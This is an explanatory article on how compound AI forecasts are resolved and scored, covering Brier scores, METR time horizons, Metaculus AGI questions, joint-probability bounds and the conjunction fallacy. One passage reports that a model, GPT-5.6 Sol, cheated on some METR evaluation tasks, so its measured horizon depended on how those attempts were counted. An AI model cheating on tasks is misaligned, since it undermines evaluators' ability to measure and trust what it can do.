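# Testing and scoring AI forecasts that require many capabilities at once

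## How does a forecast with many conditions differ from a forecast about one benchmark?

An AI forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, usually with a probability. Researchers, forecasting websites, survey organisations and bettors all make these forecasts, which differ a good deal in how much they cover.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A single-threshold forecast is a prediction that one named measure will reach one named value by a certain date, for example, that some model will score 90% on a particular mathematics test by the end of 2027. A compound forecast is about something broader, such as "general" AI, and lists several capabilities a system must have. Each required capability is a condition, and whether the forecast is true depends on the conditions taken together. The forecasting site Metaculus has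 well-known questions of this kind, with conditions that range from passing exams to assembling a model car.

### Probabilities, resolution and scores

A 70% forecast leaves a 30% chance that the event won't happen, so a single outcome can't prove the forecast right or wrong. We can check whether about 70% of the events happen across many such forecasts. But it takes many questions to distinguish a good 70% forecast from one that should have been 60%, and AI forecasting has few interesting questions, which take a long time to resolve.

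A forecast can be scored only after someone officially decides what happened. That decision is the resolution, and the resolution criteria specify which test and version to use, which systems count, whose report to trust, and the deadline. Most questions resolve to yes, no, a number or a date, but some get no answer. In March 2024, romeodean (2024) posted *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?* on Metaculus, referring to tasks from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The platform annulled the question, which means it closed the question without an answer.

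Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect the best score when they report the probability they believe. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and reporting 0.5 also gives 0.25. For a belief p and a report q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², and the second term is zero only when q equals p. Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the rule used the absolute difference instead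 of the square, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1.0, so she would do best by claiming to be certain.

### Four ways of combining conditions

A single-threshold forecast needs no rule for adding things up. A compound forecast does, and its author has four main options.

- All-conditions rule: the forecast comes true only if AI meets every condition. Example: a system must pass the exam, the conversation test and the video game, and one failure means no.
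- Count rule: the forecast comes true if AI meets at least a stated number of the conditions. Example: any eight of ten listed tasks.
- Averaging rule: someone combines the results into one number, so strength in one can offset weakness in another. Example: the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks.
- Best-match rule: judges choose which of several described scenarios the world most resembles. Example: a survey question, quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), about how many panelists will pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match at the end of 2030.

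The choice of scoring rule can determine whether a forecast counts as correct. Suppose a model scores 95, 92, 88 and 45 on four tests with a pass mark of 80. The forecast fails under the all-conditions rule. It comes true under a count rule of three in four, and under an averaging rule with a threshold of 80, since the mean is exactly 80. Under the best-match rule, the result depends on how the author worded the scenarios and how heavily the judges weigh the 45.

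Many compound forecasts also require a single system to meet all the conditions. This is stricter than requiring each condition to be met by some system, though the two are easy to confuse. If one company's language model passes the exams and another company's robot builds the model car, each condition has been met, but not by the same system. A single system that meets them all might come years later, or never, if companies find it cheaper to keep building specialised products. The requirement also raises the question of what counts as one system when a model can call on other programs for help.

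### What makes a forecast testable

People often call a forecast "testable" or "vague" as if that were one property. It is more useful to ask four things:

- Can anyone check each condition?
- When will the answer arrive?
- Would competent people agree on it?
- How much does the answer reveal about the belief under test?

Forecasts differ in how easily they can be scored and in how much their results reveal about general ability. "An AI will beat a certain chess program by Friday" can be checked soon and without dispute, but the result would be almost no evidence of general ability. "AI will have transformed science by 2040" would be much stronger evidence if it came true, but it is slow to resolve, hard to check and open to dispute.

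### A single-threshold example: METR's 80% time horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. It also puts the questions to superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, and to members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts made between April 20 and May 11, 2026 of the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would achieve by the end of the year. The figure at the start was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

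According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed, though for some tasks it has to estimate the time. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success against the time a human needs. The 80% horizon is the task length at which that curve passes through 80%, so a horizon of three hours means that METR predicts four successes in five on tasks that take a human expert three hours. The horizon is not the time a model can work unattended, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

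A median of 3.4 hours amounts to a single-threshold forecast: a 50% chance that the measure reaches 3.4 hours by December 31, 2026. (A 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so anyone who wanted to grade the panel would need its probabilities for other values too.)

This forecast is easy to check by the standards of the field, because software can mark the tasks automatically and METR publishes its results. But only METR produces the number, and it does not promise to measure every notable model. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published horizon. Measurements are also less reliable for long tasks. When it released the current version of the test in January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and in May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A threshold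 of 3.4 hours is well below that limit. The panel also forecast when a model would reach eight hours at 80% success (the experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028), and that result will depend more on tasks that few humans have been timed on.

Most of the answer arrived before the survey closed. On May 8 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median for the whole year and 18 minutes short of the experts'. Anyone who filled in the survey in its last three days could have looked the figure up first. Because the question concerns the highest value of the year, it can resolve yes on any day but can't resolve no until December 31, and probably later. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, so one released at Christmas would have no horizon by New Year. The resolution criteria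 therefore have to specify whether a figure published in January counts.

Competent people would agree about what METR published, but much less about what the number ought to be. In March, METR (2026) posted a note on its own modelling choices, which suggested that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, with anything from no change to a 50% increase hard to rule out. A 10% increase would move Mythos from just under the experts' median to just over it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and included the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The time in which horizons double changed far less, by under 10% in every variant. A forecast about the trend would therefore depend less on such modelling choices than a forecast about one model's score, although the second sounds more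 precise.

The worst case so far concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported that the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated attempts in which the model had cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) puts the 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. A question about whether the horizon exceeds some value between those two can't be resolved until someone decides how to count the attempts. METR also changed the measure during the year. Its November 20 update, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A question written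 in April therefore needs a rule for which version of the measure decides it.

These defects are real, but I think they are manageable, because a careful question writer could deal with nearly all of them in a paragraph of detailed rules.

 

How much the answer reveals is harder to determine, and the forecast's fine print can't help. Suppose someone believes that AI will soon be able to do most office work. To use invented percentages, she might give the horizon a 95% chance of reaching 3.4 hours if her belief is true and perhaps 85% if it is false, since coding can improve faster than other skills. By Bayes' rule, a yes would multiply the odds that her belief is true by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, which is hardly any evidence for it. A no would multiply them by 0.05/0.15, or one third, which is much stronger evidence against it.

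A longer time horizon does reflect an ability to do harder tasks, at least in the panel's range of 1.5 to 3.4 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but that above that range difficulty climbs steadily with human time. Nobody knows, however, how to translate hours into broader ability. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had used the horizon to predict when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. They now consider it a huge weakness of the method that no one can tell which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does.

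### Why forecasters add conditions

A model can pass a benchmark without having the general ability that made people care about the benchmark. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that models do worse on messier tasks and when graders judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index, so even an average over many benchmarks can miss weaknesses an employer would notice.

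The investor Ramez Naam thinks the gap is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the best 80% horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company (about 12 minutes). The ratio deserves little weight, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from Epoch's index, well beyond the range in which METR trusted its test, and the two figures come from different kinds of task. However, the direction of the gap fits what METR and Epoch found.

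Adding conditions is the natural way to keep a narrowly trained model from satisfying a forecast. A model that is only very good at self-contained coding problems will fail a requirement to hold a long conversation or handle physical parts, and if a model passes every condition, narrow training is a less likely explanation. But every condition also needs a test and somebody willing to run it. If all conditions must be met, the forecast can't resolve yes until the slowest one is, and it may resolve no only because the least interesting one wasn't. The conditions closest to what people mean by general ability also tend to need human judges. The same LEAP survey's question about general AI, for example, depended on whether most panelists would agree that it exists.

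Narrow questions also give forecasters more practice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists a shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, along with benchmarks that often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models bunch near the top score. A panel can forecast the time horizon every year, see how far off it was and adjust. It can't do this with a compound question that resolves once, perhaps decades from now.

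## What happened to Metaculus's questions about general AI?

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast. Each entry is a probability or, for questions about timing, a spread of dates. The site's two best-known AI questions opened in 2020. The weak question is about the first "weakly general" AI system, and the general question is about the first "general" one. Both follow the all-conditions rule and require a single system to meet every condition. About 1,800 people have answered the weak question and 1,900 the general one. Writers on AI risk often cite the results as the date when forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI).

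### The weak question

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened the question on January 18, 2020. (Anthony is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded Metaculus.) An early copy of the criteria, reposted as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), lists four things that a typical college-educated person should find easy:

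- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind, with a silver medal for fooling the judges in text alone.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the dataset Winogrande. The items test common sense about pronouns. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" is the trophy, but if "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase.
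- Reach the 75th percentile of human students (a score of 600 in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020. The system must work from images of the exam pages and have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

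The system also has to be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. Anthony added this requirement to exclude a bundle of specialised programs.

The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers confidently and credibly state that it can do all this. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts of his choice vote. The date that counts is the day the system and its capabilities first became public.

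Metaculus first used these four conditions to define AGI itself and later called them "weakly general". In 2025 the web address of *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) still contained an older title, about the first "artificial general intelligence system". In a copy of the criteria from February 2026, the SAT condition no longer has the limit of ten exams.

### The general question

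The conditions here are harder, and only "at least some humans" need to be able to meet them. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* has a copy from February 2026, with these requirements:

- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which participants can send text, images and audio. The judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the humans and to unmask the machine. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators think the test well designed.
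- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people and with suitable robot hardware. Again, one demonstration is enough.
- Average at least 90% across all the tasks in a dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The dataset, known as MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with the first program it writes for each. The program has to pass every test case.

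Under a similar rule about unity, the system should be able to explain an answer, or report its progress and identify objects while it builds the car. Matuschak, a software designer who collects definitions of AGI in his notes, quotes this rule.

Metaculus must have rewritten these conditions at least once. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on August 23, 2020, but its conditions mention MMLU, which came out that September, APPS, which came out in 2021, and a "circa-2021" car kit. Earlier wording also required at least 75% in every MMLU subject, which was hard to satisfy in subjects where the answer key had many mistakes. Without that minimum, the condition depends on the average score. Forecasts from 2021 and 2026 therefore answer somewhat different questions, although Metaculus plots them on a single curve.

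### Which conditions has AI met?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had met three of the weak question's four conditions. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he said that GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test condition, GPT-3 the Winograd schema condition and GPT-4 the SAT condition, which left only the Atari game. These are three separate OpenAI models rather than a single system, and each of the three claims needs some correction.

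GPT-3 did not meet the Winograd condition. In OpenAI's 2020 paper, it scored just under 90% on the original schemas and 77.7% on Winogrande, the harder set that Anthony named. GPT-4 still fell short in 2023, with 87.5% on Winogrande, but Google's PaLM 2 reached 90.9% that year. AI therefore met the condition about three years later than Mollick's version implies.

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, around the 89th percentile, well above what the question requires. But OpenAI did not test it on images of the pages alone, and never published how many SAT exams were in its training data. Practice exams are common online, so any large language model has probably seen more than ten. Checking this under the old wording required a company's private records, which no company had much reason to open. Now that the limit on exams in the training data has been removed, it is hard to believe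 that a leading model would fail.

The Turing test is more doubtful. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests when it was instructed to act like a person. It is unclear whether that counts as a test "of the type that would win" a Loebner silver medal, because the contest last ran in 2019 and never awarded the medal, so there is no winning performance to compare it with. Metaculus has had trouble with this before. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) resolved as "ambiguous" about a month after it opened. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed at 60% and was still waiting for a resolution in December 2024.

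Ordinary chatbots refuse some requests and admit to being AI, and either behavior gives them away to a judge. Even with a very capable model, a developer would have to set up a version that pretends to be human.

In Montezuma's Revenge, players have to find keys and avoid traps across many rooms, and they score points so rarely that a program learning by trial and error gets almost no feedback. Anthony (2017) had already posed a question about the game, *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma’s Revenge?*, and the community's last estimate was June 2019. In 2018 a program by Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI sometimes found all 24 rooms, but it was a specialised game player and learned from about two billion frames or more. At 60 frames a second, the 100 hours allowed come to 21.6 million frames, so the program needed roughly a hundred times as many.

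So AI could explore the rooms before Anthony wrote the weak question. The remaining challenge was to explore them quickly with a system that can also converse and take exams. No lab seems to have published such a run. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes an informal test in which Operator, an OpenAI agent that controls a web browser, attempted a simplified level. It struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours.

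Operator is now an old system, and later results are more encouraging. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra performed on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and has to work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. ARC-AGI-3 is much closer to learning an Atari game than an exam is, but its puzzles are turn-based and involve no timed jumps, so it can't replace a run of the game.

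A run would also raise questions that hardly came up in 2020. A current model has probably read walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge, and the criteria don't specify whether it would still count as learning "based on just visual inputs". Most models would also need the game to pause while they think. The phrase "equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play seems to allow this, but somebody would have to decide.

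Of the general question's conditions, the one on MMLU has most clearly been met, since OpenAI reported a score of 92.3% for its o1 model in September 2024. The APPS condition is less clear. Leading developers have moved on to harder programming tests, and none seems to have published a 90% score on the APPS interview problems, although current models can very likely solve them. Nobody has announced a system that passes the two-hour Turing test or a robot that builds the model Ferrari from its instructions.

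The car requirement may matter a great deal. In October 2025, Metaculus forecast that an AI would pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test in May 2029. At about that time, its forecast for the general AI question was June 2033. Something other than the conversation had to account for the four-year gap, and the car is the obvious candidate, though only 175 people had answered the Turing question.

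### How the forecasts moved

The table shows the community median at different times, meaning the date by which forecasters thought a question had an even chance of resolving.

| Seen in | Weak question | Months ahead | General question |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | October 2026 | 22 | |
| February 2025 | | | April 2030 |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | 20 | |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 22 | |
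| September 2025 | April 2027 | 19 | |
| About November 2025 | October 2027 | 23 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 | February 2033 |
| July to October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 to 13 | November 2030 |

For eighteen months, the Metaculus median for the weak question stayed about two years away. It moved earlier once, from May 2, 2027 in July 2025 to April 16, 2027 by September. Otherwise it moved later, reaching June 23, 2028 by June 2026.

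This looks odd, because AI was beating expectations at the time. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Only AI company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

Both forecast dates then moved earlier. In the latest Metaculus listing, from some time between late July and late October 2026, the forecast for the weak question was September 3, 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 23, 2026 and November 1, 2029. The forecast for the general question was November 8, 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Neither question had resolved.

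### Why the date slipped

The passage of time without a resolution is enough to explain much of the slippage. In June 2025 the community gave the weak question a 25% chance of resolving by November 20, 2025, 50% by February 7, 2027 and 75% by December 4, 2029. A forecaster who held exactly this view, and then learned only that November 20 had passed without a resolution, would have to discard the first 25% and spread her belief over the remaining 75%. Her new median would be the date by which she had originally given a 62.5% chance of resolution (the lost 25% plus half of the remaining 75%). That date falls in the spring or summer of 2028.

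The actual median in about November 2025 was October 17, 2027, so it had moved later by less than the passage of time alone should have moved it. Extending the same calculation to June 2026 gives early 2029, but the actual median was June 2028. Forecasters could therefore have become more optimistic about AI even as the median moved later, and they probably did to some extent.

The calculation is rough because many users never return to update their forecasts, so the community median doesn't behave like one careful person's forecast. But it's normal for the predicted date to move somewhat later when people put a good deal of probability on the next few months and the event doesn't happen in that time.

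On the general question, by contrast, forecasters do seem to have become more pessimistic during 2025, or at least more pessimistic about the conditions as written. The median in February 2025 was April 2030. Nine months passing without the conditions being met would alone have moved it to late 2031 or early 2032, but it moved to June 2033.

The passage of time alone can't make a forecast date earlier, so something else must have caused the jump in the second half of 2026. The date moved almost ten months earlier on the weak question and 27 months earlier on the general one. The two questions have few conditions in common, which suggests that forecasters changed their views of AI as a whole. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers a "vibe shift" of this kind and discusses rapidly growing AI revenue, METR's time horizons and a mathematical breakthrough by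 OpenAI.

### Why the weak question is still open

Most people say the Metaculus question is still open because of the game Montezuma's Revenge. On *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market, one trader bet on no because of the game and the "unified system" requirement. The essay about Operator describes the Metaculus question as "resolved in spirit" and held open by the same two things.

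Forecasts for the game alone don't quite fit this. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* is about learning it in under 30 minutes, and in December 2024 its median was July 2025. By November 2025, Metaculus had moved it to April 2026. So that date slipped as well, by nine months in eleven. But it was still 18 months earlier than the median for the weak question, which allows 200 times as much play. People who expected a program to master the game in half an hour by April 2026 could hardly think that its difficulty would hold up the weak question until late 2027. (Only 62 people had answered the game question, and it may require less than all 24 rooms.)

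The single-system clause explains part of the gap, because a specialised player could settle the game question but not the weak one. But the clause matters less than it did in 2020. Current chatbots that accept images can already explain their mathematics and describe what is on a screen, which is most of what Anthony meant by "unified".

The biggest obstacle is probably that nobody has a good reason to run the test. Success at a 1980s Atari game doesn't help a company sell anything, and a proper Turing test needs recruits, judges and a model that pretends to be human. The criteria would also accept a credible statement from the developers. In September 2026 the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". As AGI Society points out, neither named a definition or a test. Neither used the list of four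 conditions that was already public.

This makes the state of the weak question hard to interpret. The question stays open whether systems fail the game or nobody tests them on it. The median therefore partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to run the test. A hobbyist with access to a good model could do more to resolve the question than another year of AI progress.

### Do the questions forecast AGI?

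Critics say that forecasts on these questions are about the detailed resolution conditions rather than general AI. All the weak question's tasks are short, so a system could pass them and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. A system could also automate most office work but fail the general question because it can't assemble a model car. And it isn't clear that forecasters consider the conditions at all. In late 2025, none of the most prominent "key factors" that users had added to the weak question concerned the Atari game, the SAT or the Turing test. They included an AI becoming an art student in Vienna, a Chinese war with Taiwan and limits on the electricity supply.

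The reply is that a single system that can do four such different things can presumably do many others, which is the usual argument for adding conditions. Critics answer that the wording lets a developer train one network on exactly these four tasks. That network would be unified and could explain its answers, but it might be no good at anything else.

That objection is right about the wording, but so far it has mattered little in practice. Nobody has built a system for the purpose, and the models that came closest were general-purpose ones. The results on the easier conditions are a bigger problem for the reply. General-purpose models passed the Winograd schemas and SAT mathematics in 2023, but three years later much stronger ones still fell short in Epoch AI's test of real work, so passing those two conditions was weak evidence of general ability. The game could be stronger evidence because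 it involves learning something new, but only if the model hasn't already learned the solution from a walkthrough.

Answers to a third Metaculus question suggest that people do treat the labels loosely. It asks how much time will pass between the creation of a "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI, and its median was 28.1 months in the same listing from the second half of 2026. Adding that to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the general question. Taken literally, forecasters expect superintelligence before general AI. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence. Still, this order makes very little sense if "general AI" means what most readers of the headline would assume. It does make sense if forecasters picture a superintelligent program that hasn't yet assembled the model Ferrari required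 by the general question.

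## How likely is it that every condition is met, and by when?

Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of meeting each of four conditions by the end of 2030. The chance that it meets all four could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how likely the conditions are to be met or missed together.

### Limits on the joint probability

To meet all four conditions, AI has to meet each one, so the probability that it meets all four can't be higher than the probability that it meets the least likely one.

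The lower limit comes from counting failures. Each condition has a 20% chance of failing. The chance of at least one failure is largest when no two failures ever happen together, and it is then 4 × 20% = 80%. That leaves at least 20% for the case in which nothing fails. For n conditions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general result is:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all conditions) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

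These are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Nothing tighter follows from the single probabilities alone.

If four conditions are each 80% likely to be met and are independent, the probability that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Independent means that learning whether one condition is met doesn't change the probability of the others. But conditions in AI forecasts are rarely independent, because more computing power and better training methods help with exams, conversation and video games alike.

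A simple model of this has two equally likely worlds, one with fast AI progress and one with slow progress. Each condition has a 95% chance in the fast world and 65% in the slow one, which still averages 80%. Within each world the conditions are independent. The chance of meeting all four is then 0.95⁴ = 81% in the fast world and 0.65⁴ = 18% in the slow one, or about 50% overall.

| Assumption (80% per condition) | Four conditions | Ten conditions |
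|---|---|---|
| Failures overlap as little as possible | 20% | 0% |
| Independent | 41% | 11% |
| Fast and slow worlds | 50% | 31% |
| All succeed or fail together | 80% | 80% |

The correlation between any two conditions in the fast-and-slow example is about 0.14, on a scale where 1 means that they always agree. Compared with treating the conditions as independent, even this weak correlation adds nine percentage points to the joint probability of four conditions and nearly triples that of ten. Forecasters seldom state the correlation, although it matters more as the number of conditions grows.

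Meeting one condition can also make another less likely to be met. If companies moved their robotics engineers to chatbots, AI might become more likely to succeed at conversation but less likely to succeed at assembling a model car, and the probability of both could fall below the product of their separate probabilities. For most lists of AI capabilities, though, the common causes of success probably matter more.

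Correlation matters much less when one condition is far harder than the rest. If three conditions each have a 95% chance of being met and a fourth has a 50% chance, the chance that all four are met is between 35% and 50%, and it is 43% if they are independent. Such a forecast is close to a single-threshold forecast about the hard condition.

The lower bound may not hold if one system must meet every condition. If each 80% figure is the chance that *some* system will meet that condition, the chance that a single system meets them all could be below 20%, even zero. The upper bound still holds.

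### Conditional probabilities

There is an exact way to multiply probabilities when conditions are correlated, called the chain rule. For four conditions A, B, C and D:

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Each factor is the probability that one more condition is met, given that all the earlier ones are met. The forecaster can take the conditions in any order.

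In the example with two worlds, the four factors are 80%, 83%, 85% and 88%. They rise because each success is evidence that the world is the fast one. After three successes, the probability of the fast world has risen from 50% to 76%. In the list of ten, the last condition has a 94% chance of being met once AI has met the other nine.

It's easy to make the mistake of estimating each condition by itself. A forecaster who does this gives the tenth condition 80%, when she should estimate how likely it is if the first nine are met. If she makes the same mistake for every condition and multiplies her estimates, she gets 11% instead of 31%. To reach the correct 94% for the tenth condition, she has to imagine that the first nine have been met, which would somewhat surprise her, and then revise her view of AI progress in general.

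### Why the compound date is late

Under the all-conditions rule, a compound forecast comes true on the day AI meets the last condition. That day is usually later than people expect from looking at the conditions one by one.

If four independent conditions each have a median date of January 1, 2030, each has an even chance of being met by then. The chance that all four are met by that date is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. For ten such conditions, it is 1 in 1,024.

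The median date for meeting all four conditions is the date by which each has an 84% chance of being met, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. If the date for each condition follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, that median is about the start of 2033. For ten conditions with the same individual forecasts, it's the middle of 2034.

Positive correlation between the conditions makes the compound median earlier. Suppose a fast world and a slow world are equally likely, and each condition has an 80% chance of being met by 2030 in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one. The individual medians are still 2030, but the chance that all four conditions are met by then is 21%, compared with 6% if they were independent. If the conditions always arrive together, the chance is 50%. It can't be higher, because the chance of meeting all four can't exceed the chance of meeting any one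 of them. The compound median can therefore never be earlier than the latest individual median.

This gives a quick test of whether published forecasts are consistent. The Metaculus forecasts from late 2025 pass it: the median for the general question was June 2033, four years after the median for a long Turing test. But the latest of the medians for the separate conditions is usually too early an estimate for the whole list, unless one condition is far behind the others or the conditions are almost perfectly correlated.

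### Do people judge combinations well?

People sometimes judge two conditions together to be more probable than one of them alone. The best-known evidence comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a fictional woman named Linda as an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who had been active in political causes as a student. They then asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

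This mistake, judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of its parts, is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people make it because they judge how well a description fits, and feminism fits Linda. Training in statistics helped in some versions of the test. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake. Expertise in the subject did not prevent the mistake among physicians. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank a patient's symptoms by likelihood, on average 91% ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

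Another of their experiments is closer to AI forecasting. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the chances of events in 1983. One group considered a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other considered a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Adding the invasion should have lowered the estimate, but the second group's average was more than three times the first's.

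Each forecaster saw only one version, so the inconsistency was between the groups rather than within any one person's forecasts. The same can happen on a forecasting site where different people answer different questions.

The dispute is about whether people reasoned badly or read the question differently from the experimenters. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) argued that "probability" has many everyday meanings, including plausibility. A listener who assumes that the description of Linda is there for a reason will choose a meaning that makes it relevant. They gave the problem to 18 students in Munich and asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary non-native speaker of German. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical. Fifteen students broke the rule by ranking the combination higher, and 12 of those 15 gave no mathematical explanation.

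Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated part of this. They wondered if people took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist", so they changed one option to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement. Still, 57% of 75 students rated the combination higher. They also ran a version as a bet for real money, without the word "probability". Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Of 125 students, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although the first contains the second and so can't come up more often.

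Both sides agree that the mistake becomes much rarer when experimenters ask about frequencies, such as how many people out of 100 fit each description, but they disagree about why. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews their 1996 exchange and sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme, but much less with his attempt to refute the original findings. That judgement seems right. Different readings of "probability" could explain a good part of the 85% in the Linda problem, but they don't explain the bets. It is also hard to believe that professional forecasters who chose from a scale of percentages had plausibility in mind.

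People make this error most often when the added detail fits a stereotype or supplies a cause, so it matters more for some compound AI forecasts than for others. In one problem, 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. The figure dropped to 29% when the age belonged to an unrelated man. A scenario in which AI automates research, then invents cheap robots, then transforms the economy forms more of a story than a forecast that combines an exam, an Atari game and a model car, so it would be easier to overestimate.

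### All tasks and all occupations

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI conferences or journals. They asked about full automation in two ways, and the answers showed a related inconsistency, this time with a gap of 69 years.

- All tasks: 1,714 researchers estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey's name for this is high-level machine intelligence.
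- All occupations: 774 researchers estimated when it would be possible to build machines that do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. This is "full automation of labor".

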